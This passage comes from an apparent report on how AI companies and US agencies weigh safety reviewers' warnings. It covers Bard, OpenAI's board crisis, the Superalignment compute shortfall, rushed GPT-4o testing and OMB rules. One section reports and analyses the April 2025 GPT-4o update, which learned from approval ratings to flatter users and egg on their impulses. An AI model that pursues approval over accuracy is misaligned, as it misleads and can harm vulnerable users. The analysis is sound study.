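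Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list later that month and warned them that its answers might be inaccurate. According to 9to5Google, Bloomberg also reported that managers had told ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, replied that the company was continuing to invest in the teams that applied its AI principles. That may well have been true, but a company can spend more on its reviewers while giving them less say over launches.

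Gennai may have been doing a director's job by weighing her staff's advice against other considerations. Google could have avoided much of the later argument by sending its senior leaders the reviewers' original text with Gennai's view attached. The leaders could still have launched Bard, but they would have known exactly what advice they were overriding.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

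OpenAI's board had far more power on paper than Google's reviewers. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. An expert witness named Schizer later testified that a non-profit has no owners and that its board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

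On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They did not name a product they wanted to stop. Within five days, he had his job back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

The board's authority had depended on employees' willingness to stay. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and threatened to quit unless the board resigned.

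The directors had a legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not force engineers to stay or Microsoft to keep supporting the company. Even if they had been willing to lose the company for the sake of caution, they would have gained little, because many of the same people would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, where the non-profit's board had no authority. The staff had their own reasons to want the company to survive, including shares in it, so their letter is poor evidence on whether the directors were right about Altman.

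Later evidence only loosely connects the dismissal with safety. According to a May 2025 article in The Atlantic, summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the directors had found that Altman had not been forthcoming about a range of issues, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's procedures.

More came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company went to trial. Jurors heard from former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley (Fortune, 2026), and former board members said they had raised concerns about safety processes (Courthouse News). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific evidence, testifying that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She said no when asked whether she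 thought he was telling the truth.

But Murati described a broader problem. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports her concern that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite. She had still wanted him to stay because she feared the company would fall apart.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, reached a similar view of the cause in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Trust and safety are hard to separate here, since part-time directors rely on the chief executive to tell them whether a model has passed its review. Even so, this evidence does not show that the board dismissed Altman to prevent a particular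 launch.

The trial did not settle the matter either. The witnesses were recalling events from more than two years earlier, and Musk, who brought the case, owned a competing AI company. He lost in May 2026, but the jury was not deciding whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### A promise of 20 per cent

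In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which Sutskever led with the researcher Jan Leike. Its task was to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, in practice time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

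While a chip runs a safety experiment, it can't train the next model or answer ChatGPT's users. OpenAI reviewed each team's allocation of computing power every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could request what the company called "flex" compute. A safety team could therefore have paid staff, office space and the chief executive's public support but still lack the computing power to run its experiments.

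*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on about half a dozen people who knew the Superalignment team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra computing power. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati helped make the decisions.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented figure), the team's share could have varied enormously depending on the method. In the table, a chip-month is one chip working for one month.

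| Reading of the promise | Chips for the team | Chip-months in the first ten months | Chip-months over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent each year | 2,000 throughout | 20,000 | 96,000 |
| 5 per cent each year | 500 throughout | 5,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 per cent for three years, then 17 per cent | 100, then 1,700 | 1,000 | 24,000 |

The team existed for roughly ten months. On the last reading, OpenAI could have refused almost every request in that time without formally breaking its promise. A manager who turned down a request in March could say that the chips would come later, and nobody could prove otherwise until the four years ended in July 2027. A minimum for each quarter would have made the promise much easier to check.

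The words "secured to date" also fixed the amount at the level of July 2023. If OpenAI had 10,000 chips then and its supply later grew fivefold, a team with 2,000 chips would have only 4 per cent of the total. Late delivery also slows research, because researchers use the results of one experiment to design the next. A team that gets most of its chips in the fourth year learns less in the first three than it could have.

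Chips were scarce, and the executives also had to serve ChatGPT's paying customers. A team of about 25 people might not have been able to use a fifth of the company's supply well from the first day. Quarterly reviews let a company move chips where they seem most useful. In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

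Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because they feared losing their shares under OpenAI's exit agreements, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Five sources said the shortage worsened after the board crisis, while another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after November, and according to the sources, only he had enough influence to secure chips for the team. If they are right, the team's access to chips had depended more on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues than on the public promise.

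Leike resigned in May 2024 and explained his reasons in public posts. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not say that any one refusal or launch made him leave.

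OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They preferred rigorous testing of models under development, and quick use of the results, to theoretical research on future models.

This arrangement may help safety researchers find problems sooner, because they work alongside the people building the model. But the journalist Aaron Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority, partly because it appeared to put more power directly under Altman. The researchers had also lost a budget line that outsiders could ask about. That October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding another group, the AGI Readiness team, as its leader Miles Brundage left.

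### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, days before Leike resigned. The model was the first major test of the company's Preparedness Framework, its written procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company may launch a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower on a scale that continues to "high" and "critical".

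The testers had a clear threshold but very little time. In a July 2024 Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. One of the three people said the company had arranged a party to celebrate the launch before anyone knew whether the model was safe. Fortune reported that October that the testing period was nine days.

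A representative of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough for the tests, though he accepted that the timing was "squeezed". His team had practised beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn’t cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

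OpenAI also had more than 100 people outside the company, who spoke 45 languages between them, try to make the model misbehave between early March and late June, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The critics' single week refers to a different test, so both accounts can be true. But the outside testers worked on successive versions of the model, so their early results were weaker evidence about the released version. Some of their testing also took place after the launch.

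GPT-4o passed with an overall rating of "medium", as many employees had expected. The pass does not prove that rushing the test was harmless, but no public evidence shows that the testers missed a catastrophic risk. The party is also weak evidence, because companies book rooms in advance and can cancel them.

The best feature of the process was a fallback plan that the representative had agreed on with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The company could then reject the newest version without missing its launch date, which made it much easier for leaders to listen to bad test results.

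The plan would have worked less well for a merely puzzling result, which OpenAI's testers, like the insurer's tester, would have needed time to investigate. They had one week for everything. They had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which was supposed to examine their results and advise the company's leaders, that it would have little time to do so. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch, so outside experts could not question the results before the public had the model. The team's representative recalled that he and his colleagues had concluded, "Let's not do it again." Held also said the company would allow more time in future.

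## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and how the evidence was weighed

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025. It had done well in the company's tests, and early users had liked it. The following Monday, OpenAI started to withdraw it because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that Friday, acknowledges that some of the company's testers had doubts before the launch. As at the insurer, the figures looked good and the reviewers could not say exactly what was wrong.

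### How approval can teach a model to flatter

Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Under the definition in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model pursues human approval above everything else, so its answers become more pleasing to the people who judge them without becoming better. Unearned praise is a mild form of this, but OpenAI wrote that the April version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could harm someone who had turned to ChatGPT in distress.

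Training can make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and has to decide how much each should count.

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan (the numbers are invented). A candid answer scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The candid answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6 if accuracy makes up 80 per cent of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4 if that share falls to 60 per cent.

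For the April update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the update also included several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

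### What the checks could detect

OpenAI checked the new version in four main ways before launching it.

| Check | What it covers | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could do direct harm; also answers about suicide and health | Passed |
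| Expert testing | Staff talk to the model at length and judge its behaviour | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, choices between two answers, and patterns of use among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these included a specific test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI tested for deception and for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, but it used the results mainly to track progress, and they did not directly block a launch.

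The A/B test could not fill this gap because it measured much the same approval that the training had just rewarded. If a model has learned to earn thumbs-ups, a trial that counts them will show an improvement whether or not the model's advice is good. Robodebt's savings figures had a similar flaw.

Only the expert testers noticed something was wrong. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules well, and the company informally called their work "vibe checks". The name makes professional judgement sound like taste, which may have made their doubts easier to set aside.

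### Four days in April

OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers felt something was off. They launched it, citing the positive signals from users. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and staff watched how people used the new version over the next two days. Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

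The software developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), he wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' "vibe checks". By then, the testers had turned out to be right. OpenAI did not say how often the testers had also felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so an outsider can't tell how reliable their warning was.

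The quick withdrawal also gives the operational side a reasonable argument. Within three days, real use revealed a fault that the formal tests had missed, and the update, unlike a shuttle launch, was reversible. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so the fault reached a very large number of people even in a few days. OpenAI could have learned much the same from a trial with a smaller group of volunteers, and it later said it might add such a trial for some updates.

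### What employees said later

In November 2025, The New York Times published a fuller account, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs. It reports that engineers had narrowed many candidates for the update to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

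Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and by then his team treated the rate at which users returned as an important measure. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, said the company watches this rate because it shows that people find ChatGPT useful. The rate often does reflect usefulness, but people also return to a product that flatters them.

In late 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use it more, so the finding does not show that heavy use harmed them. It is still a good reason not to treat every return visit as a success.

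The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal test result. If the employees remember correctly, however, the managers had heard from colleagues about a specific fault that the model was supposed to avoid under OpenAI's own rules.

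Neither account mentions a threat to the testers' budget or jobs. Career incentives may have played a part, as they do at companies that tie promotion to launches, but the choice of measure explains the decision well enough, since the product team wanted people to return and HH made that more likely.

The rollback also left part of the problem in place. OpenAI returned to a late-March version, known as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included GG. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received a run of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

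An A/B test compares a new version with the old one, so if the old version already flatters people, the test can show only whether the new one is more or less popular. Using the old version as the standard resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. GG stayed in use for months, and OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, only in August 2025.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody can attribute these cases to HH, which was in general use for only a few days, and some of the people might have fallen ill anyway. Until that year, OpenAI's investigators looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations but did not search conversations for signs of distress, so the company could hardly have noticed a pattern.

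### Days instead of months

A lack of time does not seem to explain the April decision, since the testers had raised their doubts before the launch. That same month, however, testers of OpenAI's new models were complaining that they had only days for work that had once taken months, the Financial Times reported. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the account to eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers. After the one-week test of GPT-4o a year earlier, OpenAI had promised more time.

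According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for the new model o3. The Financial Times' sources said testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

They had two more specific complaints. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models, or training them further on specialised data, to test how dangerous they could become if misused. The newspaper reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that engineers are still changing, instead of the version it releases.

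OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a fair answer for tests made up of thousands of fixed questions, which a computer can run overnight, but a weaker one for the kind of unease that HH caused, because somebody first has to talk to the model and work out what to ask.

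Other records do not show a steady decline. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published dates with the help of an AI model and checked some by hand. METR, which evaluates whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with a version of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Its work on o3 took 15 days according to OpenAI and three weeks according to METR. Its evaluation of GPT-5 that summer took three weeks, and it first received a version of the model four weeks before launch. These figures cover a single outside group, so OpenAI's internal testers may still have had only days.

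METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward". OpenAI had also answered a list of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Time was therefore only part of the improvement. Three weeks with good information may be worth more than a longer period spent guessing how a model was trained.

Short tests were also common elsewhere. According to miclchen, the British government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Under the European code of July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of large-scale risks. A company that took 20 business days while its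 rivals took a week would release each model about three weeks later, a significant delay for the people responsible for delivery.

### What a tester's doubt is worth

Whether to delay an update when testers object depends on how often they are right, what the A/B test can detect and who bears the consequences of a mistake. As an invented example, suppose 5 per cent of updates have a serious fault, and testers object to 80 per cent of the faulty updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones.

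Out of 1,000 updates, 50 are then faulty and 950 are sound. The testers object to 40 of the faulty ones and 190 of the sound ones, or 230 in all. An update they object to therefore has a 40 in 230 chance of being faulty, or about 17 per cent. That is more than triple the 5 per cent chance before the objection, but the update is still probably sound.

Whether a good A/B result changes that figure depends on how often faulty and sound updates pass the test. If they pass equally often, the result gives no information about faults. If faulty updates usually fail, a pass is reassuring. If the fault is flattery, faulty updates may pass more often than sound ones, and a pass would then make a fault more likely. The table assumes that, among faulty updates and among sound ones, the testers' opinion is unrelated to the A/B result.

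| What happened | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers object | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| They object, and the update passes a test that 90% of both kinds pass | 36 | 171 | 17% |
| They object, and it passes a test that 30% of faulty and 90% of sound updates pass | 12 | 171 | 7% |
| They object, and it passes a test that 90% of faulty and 60% of sound updates pass | 36 | 114 | 24% |

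In the last row, the good result is itself a reason to worry. HH may have been such a case, since its fault was part of what made it popular. The managers apparently assumed they were in the third row, where users' approval outweighs the testers' doubts. They would have been right about many faults, because users press thumbs-down when a version crashes or gives useless answers.

Suppose that a delay does 1 unit of harm, a released fault does 20, and a probe during the delay catches half of all faults. The expected harm that the probe prevents is the chance of a fault, times 20, times one half. If the chance is 17 per cent, the probe prevents about 1.7 units, which is more than the delay causes, so the company should wait. If the chance is 7 per cent, the probe prevents only about 0.7 units, and the company should launch. The break-even point is a 10 per cent chance of a fault.

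This calculation counts harm to everyone. Suppose the department that decides bears the full loss from a delay but only 40 per cent of the harm from a fault, with the rest falling on users, their families or another department's budget. If the chance of a fault is 17 per cent, a probe saves the department 0.4 × 1.7, or about 0.7 units, which is less than it loses from the delay. The department therefore launches, although waiting would be better overall. The chance of a fault would have to reach 25 per cent before a probe was worthwhile for the department, so it would launch even in the last row of the table. This can happen without anyone in the department being dishonest or careless.

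OpenAI's real figures could be higher or lower. A company that can withdraw a faulty update within days may face a cost well below 20, and at a cost of 8, launching would be the better choice in the 17 per cent case. But withdrawal limits the damage only if somebody notices the fault, and GG, which flattered users more mildly, remained in use. Lawsuits can also make the company bear more of the harm, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths.

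### The promise to let judgement block a launch

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and give more weight to expert testers. The most useful change is that users' approval would no longer be enough to justify a launch. In April, testers had needed evidence strong enough to outweigh that approval.

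The promise doesn't make clear who can block a launch, how strong the testers' doubts have to be or what would lift the block. OpenAI also said it would weigh qualitative and quantitative signals together. A manager could therefore weigh the testers' doubts, find them too slight and launch on the original date.

A product manager could also fairly object that a tester can nearly always find something that feels off. In the invented example, 190 of the 230 objections concern sound updates, so about five in six are false alarms. If the A/B test doesn't help identify faults, delaying all 230 updates loses 230 units and saves 400, so it is still worthwhile. But testers who can stop a launch may become more cautious, because people will blame them for a fault they let through and may never learn about a good update they delayed. If they objected to half of the sound updates, the delays would lose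 515 units and still save only 400. Automatic delay stops being worthwhile once testers object to more than about 38 per cent of sound updates.

The objection is therefore a good argument against an unlimited veto but a weak one against a short probe. The Model Behavior team could have asked for two days to write a hundred prompts describing foolish plans and count how often HH and a version from before March praised them. The test would not have needed new science, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own. A company that recorded every objection, including those it overrode, could also replace the invented 80 and 20 per cent with its testers' actual record. That would take time, since OpenAI had released only five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year.

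OpenAI acted on the promise to measure sycophancy. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent rarer among free users and 75 per cent rarer among paying users. A model trained on a score may learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic, so the company's figures need outside support. A team including Stanford psychiatrists provided some when it found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

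These results support the new tests but provide little evidence about the harder part of the promise, which concerns doubts that nobody has yet quantified. Commercial pressure on that part soon increased. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen", according to four people who had access to the message. He wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

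The best evidence that OpenAI had kept its word would be an update that the company held back because testers disliked its behaviour, even though it did well in an A/B test. Outsiders might never hear of such a case. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after its researchers raised concerns, but those concerns were about security, and satisfied users were not pressing for the launch.

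## United States government rules for stopping AI, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. It gave federal agencies until 1 December 2024 to put any AI that affected people's rights or safety through a set of checks, or stop using it. On 3 April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), which kept many of the checks and gave agencies another year to complete them.

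At Google and OpenAI, a launch generally went ahead unless somebody made a strong enough case against it. Both memoranda reverse this by requiring a system that has not been through the checks to stop, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. The people who want to run it therefore have to make their case first.

### Which systems the rules cover

The 2024 rules covered "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, which the 2025 rules merged into "high-impact" AI. Coverage under both depends mainly on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. Both exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so an American version of Robodebt could have been exempt from the checks.

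Each memorandum also lists uses that officials must presume are covered, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud. In 2024, the list applied to any AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Since 2025, it has applied only where the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
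| Who may decide that a listed use is not covered | Only the agency's chief AI officer, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Main checks before use | Impact assessment, real-world test, independent evaluation | Test, impact assessment with an independent review |
| Rights of those affected | Notice of a harmful decision, appeal, and a way to opt out where practicable | Human review and appeal where appropriate |
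| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB | No procedure in the main text |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in size and length and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Who may grant a waiver | The chief AI officer | The chief AI officer |

### A benefits model goes through the checks

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits has trained a model on old cases to detect fraud, and clerks suspend payments to anyone with a high score. The 2025 rules presume that this use of AI is high-impact, but the programme manager could argue that it isn't, because the clerks make the decisions.

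Whether he is right depends on what the clerks do. The government's personnel office applied the same test to hiring in August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. The AI's summary is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the applicant's records and decides from them, but it is if the official just ratifies the output. The distinction is sensible but hard to enforce. A clerk who has to clear 60 flagged files in a day may open every one and still follow the score. The personnel office also wanted to cut the average time to hire to 80 days, which gives officials a reason to read quickly.

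If the clerks do follow the score, the checks apply. The agency tests the model on 1,000 old claims. Of the 100 claims the model flags, 60 were fraudulent, compared with 50 of the 100 that clerks would have picked. Under the 2025 rules, the impact assessment must compare the system with the agency's existing process, much as Amsterdam compared Smart Check with its caseworkers. It must also cover the effects of not using the AI, so the manager can record how much fraud the clerks would miss.

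A reviewer who did not help build the model then reads the assessment. She sees that 30 of the 40 people wrongly flagged have irregular earnings and asks for a month to find out why. She may have little guidance. Collins (2026) reported in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* that in March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that OMB had not clearly explained how to evaluate and audit AI that handles sensitive information.

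Her comments have to go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk by signing the assessment. Sandra Palmen, the Dutch lawyer whose memo stayed with her managers, had no such guarantee. But the 2025 rules let the official sign despite such comments, without answering them or waiting. Young's memorandum was stricter, at least on paper. Test results were supposed to show that a system would deliver its benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. The 2025 memorandum has no equivalent requirement, so an agency can complete the same paperwork with a weaker case.

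Once the model is running, the agency has to monitor it, train the clerks and offer claimants a human review where appropriate. It also needs a plan for suspending the model if it performs badly, and must stop using it if the risks cannot be properly mitigated. OMB did not say how many wrongly suspended payments would be too many. The agency could set its own limit beforehand, such as a rule to suspend the model if more than 45% of its flags prove wrong in any month.

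The manager can lawfully run the model without finishing the checks if the chief AI officer waives those that remain. The officer can waive a check if carrying it out would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must give written reasons based on a risk assessment of that system, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary where the law allows.

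She can instead certify the model as a pilot. Three months in one county would probably qualify. OMB set no maximum length or size, but a pilot that ran for two years in ten states would be harder to defend.

### The chief AI officer's two jobs

Both administrations required every agency to have a chief AI officer who promotes AI and also oversees its risks. Under Young's memorandum, the officer's duties included advocating AI's opportunities, inside the agency and to the public, and enforcing the checks. The memorandum even allowed the officer to carry out the independent evaluation of a system if she had not been directly involved in developing it.

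The Trump administration put more emphasis on promoting AI. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in a White House statement (2025). The officers were to become "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy", according to the White House announcement quoted in Engadget's *White House wants federal agencies to maximize the use of 'American AI'*. They still had to oversee compliance, but an officer who held up a system could now appear to be doing what her superiors had just told her to stop doing.

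There are good reasons to combine the roles. An officer who keeps the agency's list of AI systems and helps teams introduce them is likely to know which ones are weak. She also advises the head of the agency, which gives her far better access to leadership than most ethics staff at technology companies had. If a check turns up a fault, she can help the team fix it and then approve the result without sending the file to another department.

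Qualified people are also scarce. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that the government had advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, of which just under 3 per cent explicitly mentioned AI skills. A small agency might struggle to fill one such post, let alone two.

The officer who decides on waivers has to judge her own success. In the benefits agency, she may have championed the fraud model and told her superiors what it would save. Refusing a waiver would then delay a project she had promised would work. The Columbia board wanted to take waivers away from NASA's programme managers for much the same reason.

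An agency could keep most of the advantages of a joint role if someone who isn't judged on AI adoption decided on waivers, but neither memorandum lets the chief AI officer delegate that decision. The officer's written reasons and the report to OMB make a bad waiver easier to trace, but only after the officer has granted it.

### What agencies did at the 2026 deadline

Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI systems, although the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to list theirs. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, about 12 per cent of the more than 3,600 uses listed. In 2024, agencies listed 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses, 16.5 per cent of a smaller total. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies may have done checks without recording them,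 so this figure does not show how many they skipped.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026. Their replies and updated inventories show several ways of handling a system that had not passed every check.

| Agency | What it changed | What remained unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Retired four high-impact uses or returned them to pre-deployment | Nothing listed; it filled in all the compliance fields for its 90 deployed uses |
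| Labor | Paused or discontinued uses that fell short, without saying how many | Nothing, according to the department |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot | Information on appeals for two others |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact | Nothing, since the requirements no longer applied to them |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact | Some requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
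| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, without saying how many | Monitoring procedures and the independent review for its one high-impact use |

NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, although its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not answered or posted an update. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But agencies had known about similar requirements since March 2024, and an AI system can keep affecting people while the staff who should check it are off work.

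Waivers played a small part. Most agencies did not mention them, and FedScoop described only one, at the Department of Energy. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned, which the department did not class as high-impact. FedScoop reported no extensions. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to report any extensions they received in 2024, but the accounts of the 2026 deadline give no count.

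Reclassification was more common. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost their protected status and eight had gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies explained the change by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Across the 2025 inventory, agencies put 110 uses in a new category for systems they had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

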